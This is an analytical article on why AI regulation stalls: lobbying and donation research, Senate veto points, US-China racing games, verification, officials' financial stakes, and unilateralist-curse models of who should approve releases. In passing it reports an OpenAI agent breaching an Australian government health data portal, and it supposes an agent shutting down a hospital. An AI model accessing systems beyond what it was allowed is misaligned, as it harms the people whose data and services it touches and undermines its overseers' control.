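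Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received about $1.1 million of support from the network and won a House seat, likewise wants "federal guardrails". That may not conflict with Leading the Future's goals, since it also says it wants federal rules. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received almost $600,000 of support, emphasizes innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to the network's position. But the network may have chosen him because he already held that view.

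### What research finds about donations and lobbying

That last possibility has complicated research on money in politics for decades. If legislators who receive oil money vote the way oil companies want, the money may have changed their votes, or the companies may have given to legislators who already agreed with them.

In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether contributions from political action committees affected votes in Congress. In about three out of four instances, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's interests. The researchers then analyzed how often House members voted with business. When they compared each member's votes over time, the apparent effect of contributions largely disappeared. Party, constituents and the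 member's own beliefs explained votes much better than contributions did.

They also argued that companies would give far more if donations reliably bought policy, because federal decisions are worth so much to them. This is good evidence that legislators don't sell their floor votes, but weaker evidence about AI policy today. The study came out before court rulings in 2010 opened the way to super PACs, and a direct contribution of a few thousand dollars may not work like an $8 million attack. Studies of recorded votes also miss bills that never reach a vote, which is the outcome an industry that wants no new law would most prefer.

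The evidence that money buys access is stronger, because Kalla and Broockman could test it with a randomized experiment. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), they worked with a political organization that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill. These members were all donors, but the organization told only about a third of the offices, chosen at random. It described the members to the other offices only as local constituents.

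When offices thought the attendees were ordinary constituents, 2.4 percent arranged for the member of Congress or the chief of staff to take part, compared with 12.5 percent when they knew the attendees were donors. With other senior staff included, the shares were 5.5 and 18.8 percent. The researchers chose at random which offices learned that the attendees were donors, so the difference cannot be due to donors having more friends in Congress or raising more interesting points.

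The percentages are based on few meetings, about 8 of 64 offices compared with 3 of 127, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's position. AI executives probably gain less access from an additional donation than these donors did, because officials already want to meet them. Donations may matter more to a small company or advocacy group that officials have never heard of.

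In *A Fistful of Dollars* (2012), the economists Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel studied lobbying by mortgage lenders before the 2008 financial crisis, focusing on the companies rather than the politicians. They matched the lenders' lobbying reports with records of their mortgages. They mention that two large lenders, Ameriquest and Countrywide, spent $20.5 million and $8.7 million respectively on lobbying and political donations between 2002 and 2006, when Congress was considering limits on abusive lending.

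From 2000 to 2007, lenders that lobbied more on mortgage rules made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. Their lending grew faster, and so did the share of their loans they sold to investors, who took on the risk. In 2008, borrowers fell behind on their payments more often in areas where these lenders had expanded fastest. The lenders' share prices did unusually badly when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and unusually well when the government announced a bailout.

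The study does not establish that lobbying stopped Congress from acting. Reckless lenders had more to lose from tighter rules, so they had more reason to lobby whether or not it worked. But the study suggests that the companies most active in opposing safety rules can be the ones that most need them. To apply this to AI companies, regulators would need to know what each one lobbied for, since some of them favor more oversight.

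### Why blocking a law is cheaper than passing one

An AI developer that wants to avoid federal safety tests does not need Congress to pass anything, just as mortgage lenders did not. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, shows that this is usually a strong position. The researchers randomly chose 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington around 2000, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for up to four years. Policy did not change on about 60 percent of the issues.

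The side with more money did not win much more often, but money could still have mattered, since rich and poor groups were often allies and opponents matched one another's efforts. The researchers point out that existing policy already reflects the power that groups had when it was made, so a wealthy industry may look unsuccessful because it is defending advantages it won long ago or asking for more. When policy did change, it tended to change a great deal, so the advantage of the status quo can end suddenly.

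Blocking a bill in Congress is easier than passing one because a bill can be stopped at many stages. It normally has to get through committees and win a majority in the House of Representatives. In the Senate, it usually needs 60 of the 100 votes, because a minority can otherwise prolong debate and prevent a final vote. Some budget bills need only a simple majority, but Senate rules largely confine these to taxes and spending. The president must then sign the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto.

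Suppose an AI safety bill has an 80 percent chance of passing the House, a 50 percent chance in the Senate after that, and a 50 percent chance of becoming law once it reaches the president. Its overall chance is 20 percent. If supporters spend enough to make the House certain to pass it, the chance rises only to 25 percent. If opponents persuade one committee chair to keep the bill off the agenda, the chance falls to zero. The same budget therefore achieves more for opponents, because supporters have to win at every stage.

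These obstacles remain after the Democratic victory in November. Democrats will hold at least 55 Senate seats in January, according to CBS News. If they hold exactly 55 and all agree, they will need 5 Republicans to reach 60 votes and 12 to override a veto by President Trump. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" (quoted by NDTV Profit).

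The industry needs only 41 senators to block a bill, so it can lose many elections and still succeed. It does not have to change all 41 senators' beliefs about AI, because some will oppose a bill out of party loyalty, dislike of regulation or fear of China. Access to undecided senators is especially useful, because a lobbyist who gets a meeting can ask for an exemption or a further study, and a senator who wants to avoid a fight may accept one of these more readily than vote against safety. A weaker bill may then pass, or supporters may run out of time.

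Public anger works against this advantage. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending. That is plausible for a recorded vote on a well-publicized bill, but less so for the wording of an exemption or for a bill that dies in committee, because few voters will hear of either.

The same veto points also make one of the industry's main goals harder to reach. Leading the Future wants a federal law that preempts state AI laws, because states can keep passing and enforcing their own if Congress does nothing. That law would need a House majority, usually 60 senators and the president's signature, while Public First only has to block it. If neither network can get its preferred bill through Congress, the country will have no federal testing requirement, and developers will still have to obey state laws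 like the one Bores wrote.

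## What do governments themselves gain from leaving AI unrestricted?

AI companies would have allies in government even if they did no lobbying and spent nothing on campaigns. Officials want economic growth, tax revenue, rising share prices, strong armed forces and a lead over rival countries, and many believe that restricting AI would put these at risk.

### Growth, taxes and share prices

Suppose AI adds half a percentage point to growth every year for ten years. A $30 trillion economy would then be about $1.5 trillion larger than it would have been without AI. If taxes take 17 percent of output, the government would collect about $255 billion more a year. It would lose all of that revenue if it banned AI, but only about $6 billion a year by the end of the decade if it required tests that delayed the gains by three months. The prospect of growth is therefore a much stronger argument against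 a ban than against required testing.

The extra revenue could also be smaller than this. The US government gets most of its money from income and payroll taxes on individuals, so if AI replaces workers and their pay becomes company profit, revenue may grow more slowly than output.

The British government used the growth argument in January 2025, when it published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* and said that AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year to the country, averaged over a decade. The plan described Britain's light regulation as an advantage over stricter countries and advised ministers to preserve it. President Trump said on September 29, 2026 that governing AI together with China's leader, Xi Jinping, would hurt American AI companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

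Share prices matter to politicians because they react at once. If a new rule cut Nvidia's share price by 5 percent, shareholders would lose about $300 billion in a day and the news would report it, but nobody would see the catastrophe that the rule made less likely. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump telling a Fox News correspondent in November that he was open to "reasonable" AI regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

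Trump said this after the midterms, and he cannot run again, so his own re-election doesn't explain it. He may care about his party's prospects or see a rising stock market as a measure of success. A president with either motive would resist a rule that frightened investors, even if no company asked him to.

### Military and intelligence uses

Armies already use AI to recognize objects in drone footage, analyze intelligence and assess threats, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* describes. On September 30, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. Governments often exempt such uses from their own rules. Even the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

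A dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 showed that the US government would also fight a developer's own restrictions. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems, and Anthropic sued. The dispute was about who decides how the military uses a model, so it is only indirect evidence of how the Pentagon would treat a law on safety testing.

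Military officials also have reason to want some restrictions, because a weapon that does not follow orders is useless to a commander. In June, Senator Mark Kelly, a member of the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills to keep humans accountable for military decisions and to preserve soldiers' skills. Congress has not passed either bill.

### Racing as a game between two states

Rivalry with China is the reason American officials give most readily. Trump cited it on September 13, when he played down the need for checks on AI, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In November, he said "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. Whether rivalry makes restraint unwise depends on how dangerous the race is and how much a state gains by winning it.

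Suppose each of two states must choose whether to race or to restrain its developers by making them test new models and hold back dangerous ones. A state that races alone gains a lead worth 10 points, and its rival loses 10. If both make the same choice, neither gains a lead. Racing also creates a chance of a catastrophe in which each state would lose 500 points. The table shows one state's average result under three assumptions about that chance.

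| Chance of catastrophe | Both restrain | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% if one races, 2% if both do | 0 | +5 | −15 | −10 |
| 3% if one races, 4% if both do | 0 | −5 | −25 | −20 |
| 3% if one races, 6% if both do | 0 | −5 | −25 | −30 |

At the lowest level of risk, a state does better by racing, whether or not its rival races. It gets 5 instead of 0 if the rival restrains itself, and −10 instead of −15 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get −10, although each would get 0 if both restrained themselves. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

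When the chance of disaster is 3 percent if one state races and 4 percent if both do, racing alone is too dangerous to be worth the lead, so each state prefers restraint if the other restrains itself. But if its rival is already racing, most of the danger exists anyway, and the state does better by joining in. This is an assurance game, in which the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. With these numbers, a state should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

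If joining a rival in the AI race would raise the risk from 3 to 6 percent, a state should hold back even while the rival races. A government that believed this would regulate its own developers without waiting for a treaty.

Whether racing is the better choice depends as much on the value of winning as on the danger. If the lead were worth 40 points instead of 10, racing would be the better choice in all three cases. "Whoever wins SI wins" is a claim that the lead is worth a great deal, and officials who believe it can accept that AI is dangerous and still want to race.

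The game also assumes that a state that restrains itself loses its lead, which may not be true. Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot". If he is right, the country could spend several months testing a model and still be ahead when the model was released. American officials nevertheless usually cite the lead as something that regulation would endanger.

### What verification changes

Verification can make an agreement stable even in the prisoner's dilemma. If one state breaks a mutual promise of restraint, and the other detects this early and starts to race too, the cheater gets −10 instead of 5. Cheating then leaves a state better off on average only if the chance of detection is below one in three. In the assurance game, inspections work by giving each state enough confidence in the other to keep its own promise.

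In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to help enforce a limit on large training runs. During training, specialized chips would occasionally save a copy of the numbers that make up the model. The developer would keep a record of how it trained the model, and inspectors would check that the saved copies matched the record. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that a developer could not train a model on hidden ones. The system would be less useful for checking whether a developer took its safety tests seriously.

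Some kinds of openness could make an AI race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled teams that can develop AI faster by taking less care. In the model, the danger rose as the teams learned more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to skip safety precautions. Inspectors would ideally confirm that a rival is following the rules without revealing how capable its models are.

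### The US-China dialogue

The current talks between the United States and China began partly out of fear. Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, officials discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel because Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed to start an official dialogue. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) points out that the two countries had not held one since May 2024.

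The United States sent technical experts to that earlier meeting, in Geneva, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks as a way to stabilize relations, while the United States saw them more as a way to manage security risks.

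In September, the United States and China announced that they would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, talk again by November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that China's uses the term "AI". The United States had kept its chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

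A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if an American AI agent accidentally shut down a hospital in Shanghai, Chinese officials might take it for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

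On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements a week later still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

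Before meeting Xi for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump told other leaders that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes the phrase as "robust regulation". The first wording rejects only international rules, while the second rejects strict rules of any kind.

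Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. China's account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the countries should prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, Centrum.cz notes. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

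These commitments would be easy to make even in a prisoner's dilemma, because none of them slows either country's developers. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". The talks are therefore weak evidence that either government would accept limits on its own companies. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the two countries can achieve given their relationship. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. China would stay permanently behind if an agreement froze both countries' progress, and the United States would lose its lead if the agreement let China catch up.

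Trump and Xi also had other reasons to meet. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, said farm trade was easier to advance than AI and could help Trump politically after his party's midterm losses. The Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen thinks Xi wanted to "keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

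### Public stakes and private holdings

Governments can also have a direct financial interest in AI companies. In August 2025, Intel announced that the US government would buy 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, using money from grants it had already awarded. The purchase covered 433.3 million shares, so each $10 rise in the share price adds about $4.3 billion to the stake's value. But Intel makes chips, not frontier models. The government has no seat on its board, and nobody has shown that the stake changed an AI rule.

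Some governments have a financial stake in AI developers. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, so a rule that delayed those companies' models could reduce the value of its shares.

Washington also takes a share of some chip sales to China. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on these chips when they enter the United States on their way to China. If Chinese companies bought $10 billion of chips, the government would collect $2.5 billion, or about 0.05 percent of its annual revenue. Bessent described a "paucity of orders," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026),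 so actual sales look weak.

The government tightened controls despite this income. In November, the Commerce Department announced that data center operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a license before giving customers there access to advanced American chips. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad, so security fears evidently outweighed revenue.

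The government is a customer of the companies it might regulate. In 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An agency that depends on a model may hesitate to support a rule that could take the model out of service. But a large customer can also demand safety tests as a condition of purchase, without any new law.

Officials' own investments raise a different concern. Federal law generally bars executive officials from working on matters that affect their personal finances, but they can get waivers, and the law does not cover the president or vice president. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, received such waivers. In November 2025, the *New York Times* reported that he had kept at least 449 investments in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict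 of interest. His disclosures confirm that he had the investments but do not show that they shaped his advice, since he had favored light regulation of technology before he took office.

In January 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a senior official of the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business just before the 2025 inauguration. Months later, the Trump administration agreed to let the Emirates buy large numbers of advanced AI chips. The White House denied any connection. The timing is a reason to investigate, but the administration also had strategic reasons for the chip deal, such as keeping the Emirates from buying Chinese technology.

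### China, where leaders don't need votes

China's national leaders do not face competitive elections, so the country offers a rough test of how much elections hinder AI regulation. If elections were the main obstacle, China's government should find it easier than elected governments do to restrict AI.

China does restrict AI in some ways. Since August 2023, it has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and has banned content that incites people to overthrow the state. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. Rules on AI services that imitate human personalities took effect on July 15, 2026. The draft published the previous December required these services to remind users to take a break after two hours and to bring in a human if a user talked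 about suicide. The *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba decided to disable custom humanlike agents before the rules took effect. The companies evidently expected the government to enforce them.

These rules concern what AI says to the public more than what a very capable model could do. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they do not cover the stage at which a developer might first lose control of a model. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and biological weapons, but it is non-binding guidance. In the summer of 2026, Xi called for more laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

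China has promoted AI as eagerly as the United States has. In early 2025, it set up a state-backed AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). That August, it set a goal in its "AI Plus" plan for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027.

Governments that don't depend on votes have other motives. The Chinese Communist Party wants to prevent unrest and stay in power, which explains its strict rules on content. It also wants to reduce its dependence on American technology. Local officials want promotion. In *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), Li and Zhou found that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted when their economies grew faster, which would give them a reason to welcome AI companies. But in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), Shih, Adolph and Liu found no sign that growth helped officials rise within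 the party's elite, where connections to senior leaders mattered more.

China's record suggests that removing elections would not by itself produce rules on catastrophic risk. A government that does not fear voters can regulate quickly, but it will first regulate what threatens its leaders. The effect of elections cannot be isolated from one country's record, though, because China also differs from the United States in its courts, press and economy.

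### Selfish reasons to restrict AI

A government can also want to restrict AI for its own benefit, most obviously because it fears losing power to companies. In November 2020, China stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from holding what would have been the world's largest stock market listing, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized regulators. It then fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. These measures frightened investors and cost Chinese shareholders a lot of money, so a government that feels challenged will sometimes sacrifice the market value that Trump wants to protect.

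Fear of rivals can also lead governments to restrict AI. The United States limits chip exports in order to slow China, even though it gives up sales by doing so. These limits could reduce catastrophic risk if Chinese developers are less careful than American ones, but they don't make American models safer, and they may convince China that the United States will never accept an equal agreement.

Countries that cannot win the AI race have the most to gain from rules that bind everyone. Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada said in November that the lack of global governance of AI was an "enormous risk". Canada would share the harm from a catastrophe, but it has little chance of gaining the lead and little power to make the leading countries agree to such rules.

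AI systems themselves may frighten officials more than arguments about them do. An OpenAI agent has breached an Australian government health data portal, according to VOA. Alarm over Mythos shifted the position of an American administration that had shown little interest in talks with China. Leaders who lost control of AI would lose their own power, so even a selfish government has a reason to prevent that.

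A government that fears a model may prefer to keep it for its own use rather than stop it. Criminals could use a model that can find flaws in any computer system to attack a country's power grid, but the same model would help the country's intelligence service if no one else had it. Officials acting in their own interest might ban its public release and keep using it in secret, where outside experts could not check whether it was under control.

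## Are officials less biased than company leaders about catastrophic risk?

Officials and company leaders can both put their own institution's interests ahead of the public's. An official might hide a dangerous model so that spies can use it, and a company leader might release one too early. People who want officials to have the last word on AI often assume that officials would judge the danger more fairly, since few of them have large stakes in AI companies. That assumption is hard to check, partly because people use "bias" for several problems that need different remedies.

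### Four kinds of bias

Suppose a ferry owner keeps the fares from each crossing and has insured the ship. The owner may then sail in a storm that the passengers would refuse to risk, even if the owner judges the danger accurately, because the owner's stakes differ from theirs. Heavy fines for accidents could correct this.

Another owner, who badly needs the fares, reads the forecast and sincerely concludes that the forecasters are exaggerating. This is motivated reasoning, in which people reach the belief that suits their interests and think they are being impartial. Fines work less well here because the owner doesn't expect to pay them. It would be better to have someone who doesn't need the fares judge the forecast.

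A ferry line can also end up with reckless captains because people who fear storms look for other work. A captain with an ordinary temperament and no money at stake can still make a common error of judgment, such as underestimating the risk of a wave larger than any he has met in 200 safe crossings.

Officials usually know less about AI models than the companies that build them, so they could be less biased than company leaders and still make worse decisions. Ignorance differs from bias because it can make officials too cautious as easily as too bold, and better information corrects it.

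Motivated reasoning is especially hard to notice in oneself. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of students negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both students read the same case file, and failing to agree cost them money. When the students knew which side they were on before reading the file, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side apparently changed how they read the evidence. A president who promised early on to win the AI race has read years of safety research as an interested party, just as an AI executive has.

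Who chooses to run an AI company could also matter a great deal. Suppose 100 qualified engineers estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, their estimates are spread evenly between 1 and 20 percent, and only those with estimates below 5 percent are willing to run an AI company. Company leaders would then put the chance at about 3 percent on average, compared with about 10 percent for the whole group, even if everyone judged honestly. Some worried people do run AI companies, though. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly".

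### How much danger would each of them accept?

Differences in stakes are easier to analyze than the other biases because a simple formula can describe them. Suppose someone is deciding whether to build a powerful AI system that has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe. Success would bring that person a private gain *g*, and a catastrophe would bring a private loss *l*. If the person doesn't build it, there is a chance *r* that a rival builds an equally dangerous system.

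Going ahead brings an expected gain of (1 − *p*)*g*. It adds only *p*(1 − *r*)*l* to the expected loss, because the rival might have caused the same catastrophe. The person does better by going ahead when the gain is larger than the added loss, which happens when

*p* < *g* / (*g* + (1 − *r*)*l*).

The table applies the formula to some imaginary decision-makers. The numbers are illustrations and do not estimate anyone's real stakes.

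| Decision-maker | *g* | *l* | *r* | Goes ahead if the chance of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with society's stakes and no rivals | 1 | 99 | 0 | 1% |
| Company leader with no rivals | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10% |
| Company leader with strong rivals | 1 | 9 | 0.8 | 36% |
| Someone with society's stakes and strong rivals | 1 | 99 | 0.8 | 5% |
| President who can stop domestic companies but not foreign ones | 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 18% |
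| Inspector who gains little by approving a system | 0.1 | 9 | 0.5 | 2% |

Even without rivals, the company leader accepts ten times as much risk as society would want, because the leader's potential gain is large compared with losing one life and one fortune in a catastrophe. Strong rivals increase the risk the leader will accept. They also increase it for someone who shares society's stakes, from 1 percent to about 5 percent, so going ahead because others will is not always selfish.

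Officials would lose about as much as executives in a catastrophe, since both would lose their lives, families and positions. They differ more in what they would gain. A president may value growth, a rising stock market and a lead over China as highly as an executive values profit. An inspector who approves a model gains almost nothing if it works well and may lose their career if it doesn't. In the table, the inspector's limit is therefore close to the 2.0 percent limit of a public-spirited person facing the same rivals. If the inspector gained even less, they would be too cautious and block systems worth the risk.

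Officials' clearest advantage is that they can lower *r* by binding all domestic companies at once. Foreign rivals still keep *r* above zero, and a government that exaggerates the foreign threat will accept too much danger even if it wants what is best for society.

Company leaders often add that their own system would be safer than a rival's. Suppose a developer thinks its own system would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 15 percent chance, and that the rival is 80 percent likely to build one if the developer holds back. Holding back then leaves a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. If the rival would give up after losing the race, going ahead lowers that to 10 percent, so even a leader with nothing to gain should go ahead. But if the rival is just as likely to build its system anyway, going ahead raises the chance to about 21 percent. Every developer also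 has an incentive to believe that it is the careful one, though they can't all be right.

### One judge or five

Even if every company leader cared only about the public and judged without bias, they could still make a dangerous decision as a group, because one leader's misjudgment can be enough. In 1859, Thomas Austin released a couple of dozen English rabbits in Australia because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done so before him and had not. But his mistake was enough, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

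*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem. When any member of a group can start a project alone, the most optimistic member decides whether it happens. The larger the group, the more likely someone has overestimated the project's value.

In their model, each person estimates a project's value with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose the project is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of these errors below zero. A person then approves it only if they overestimate its value by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16 percent of the time. The chance that five independent developers all reject it is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 percent. With ten developers, that chance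 rises to 82 percent.

A single regulator whose judgment is no better than a developer's would approve the same project only 16 percent of the time. Even a regulator with much worse judgment, who approved 40 percent of such projects, would let through fewer than the five developers would. The case for a regulator therefore does not depend on officials being wiser or less selfish than executives.

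Developers could in principle solve the problem themselves by being more careful than their own estimates suggest. Bostrom and colleagues calculate, for one version of the model, that if two people can each start a project, each should do so only if they estimate its value at about half a standard deviation or more above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation. But this works only if everyone follows the same rule and knows roughly how many others are deciding. An AI company that adopted the rule alone would mostly be letting less careful competitors go ahead.

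A much cruder rule works almost as well. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, describes a rule under which the tallest person decides and everyone else complies. Height has nothing to do with wisdom, but having only one judge removes the bias toward action. President Trump proposed something similar in September when he said that the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*). The weakness of relying on one judge is that nothing corrects that judge's own biases. If the judge would approve 90 percent of harmful projects, the public would be safer with the five developers.

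Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, raised a related objection after Amodei asked Congress for stricter rules in November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he said the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure, and that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The objection is fair, but it is a better reason to constrain the regulator than to have no regulator.

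The model also probably overstates the problem in AI, because it assumes that the developers' errors are independent. AI companies read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If all five always reached the same judgment, they would approve the harmful project 16 percent of the time, the same rate as the regulator.

A single regulator also blocks some good projects. If a project is as beneficial as the earlier one was harmful, the regulator blocks it 16 percent of the time, while at least one of five developers almost always goes ahead. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this argument to defend people who act without permission, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The argument is strong for most technologies, because society can withdraw a bad product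 and keep a good one, but it is much weaker for a model that could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any member of a group can stop a project. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Suppose five people or bodies in Washington must all accept a useful AI safety law, and each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The law would fail 58 percent of the time. The United States now has both problems, since any developer can release a model alone and many officials can block a law against it.

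Vetoes are more useful when they apply to the models themselves. If a release needed the approval of both the developer and a regulator, and their errors were independent, they would let through only 2.5 percent of harmful models but block 29 percent of beneficial ones. Blocking that many beneficial models would be unacceptable for ordinary products, but it could be justified for the few models with the most dangerous abilities.

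### Experiments on politicians

These arguments assume that officials judge about as well as executives. Experiments can at least measure how politicians compare with ordinary citizens. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared how members of parliament and citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel responded to the same decision problems. The results below come from the online supplement, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

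| Task | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the riskier response to a disease outbreak | 63% (53–71) | 54% (51–57) |
| Voted to extend a loan program that had lost money | 84% (80–87) | 71% (70–72) |
| Chose the economic plan described as current policy | 67% (63–72) | 64% (63–66) |
| Average sum needed to make them wait two years instead of taking $10 million soon | $14.3 million (13.9–14.7) | $14.6 million (14.4–14.8) |

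In the disease task, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Some participants read the outcomes described as lives saved, and others read the same outcomes described as deaths. Politicians chose the gamble 41 percent of the time when they read about lives saved and 80 percent when they read about deaths. For citizens, the figures were 36 and 71 percent, so the wording affected both groups about equally. If officials think about AI in the same way, they may take more risks when advisers talk about "losing" to China than when advisers describe the same choice as a possible gain.

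The evidence that politicians take more risks overall is weak. The percentages in the table are estimates from a statistical model, and the groups' actual answers differed by only 3 to 6 points in each country.

The loan task produced the only clear difference between politicians and citizens. Participants read that a government had lent $500 million to small businesses and got back either $50 million or $200 million less than expected. The department in charge wanted another $100 million, which it said would recover the shortfall and pay for itself. Politicians were more likely than citizens to support the request. Sheffer and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to keep spending because money has already been lost. But the request was worth approving for anyone who believed the department, since the extra $100 million would bring back at least $150 million. Politicians were also slightly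 less willing to continue after the larger loss than after the smaller one, although that difference may be due to chance. They may trust a department's forecasts more than citizens do, which would be a weakness in someone who has to judge a safety claim.

The waiting task is the most relevant to catastrophic risk, and politicians did no worse on it than citizens. They chose between $10 million for a community center built within six months and a larger sum after two years. Telling them about an upcoming election had no clear effect. Politicians also answered more consistently. The researchers excluded about half of the citizens for contradictory answers but only 30 percent of the politicians. That may be because the politicians answered during an interview, while the citizens filled in an online survey.

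Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are at least as prone to common errors as other people. Their results better support the claim that politicians are equally prone to these errors than the claim that they are more prone.

In two of the three scenarios in an experiment with 211 Dutch local politicians, participants judged a detailed event more likely than a broader one that included it. One scenario was about a town making national headlines, either for any reason or because of a terrorist attack on a public holiday. Headlines about an attack can't be more likely than headlines for any reason, but an attack is easier to imagine. People who make this error may pay too much attention to AI dangers with an obvious story, such as a terrorist who designs a virus, and too little to a loss of control that could happen in many unspectacular ways.

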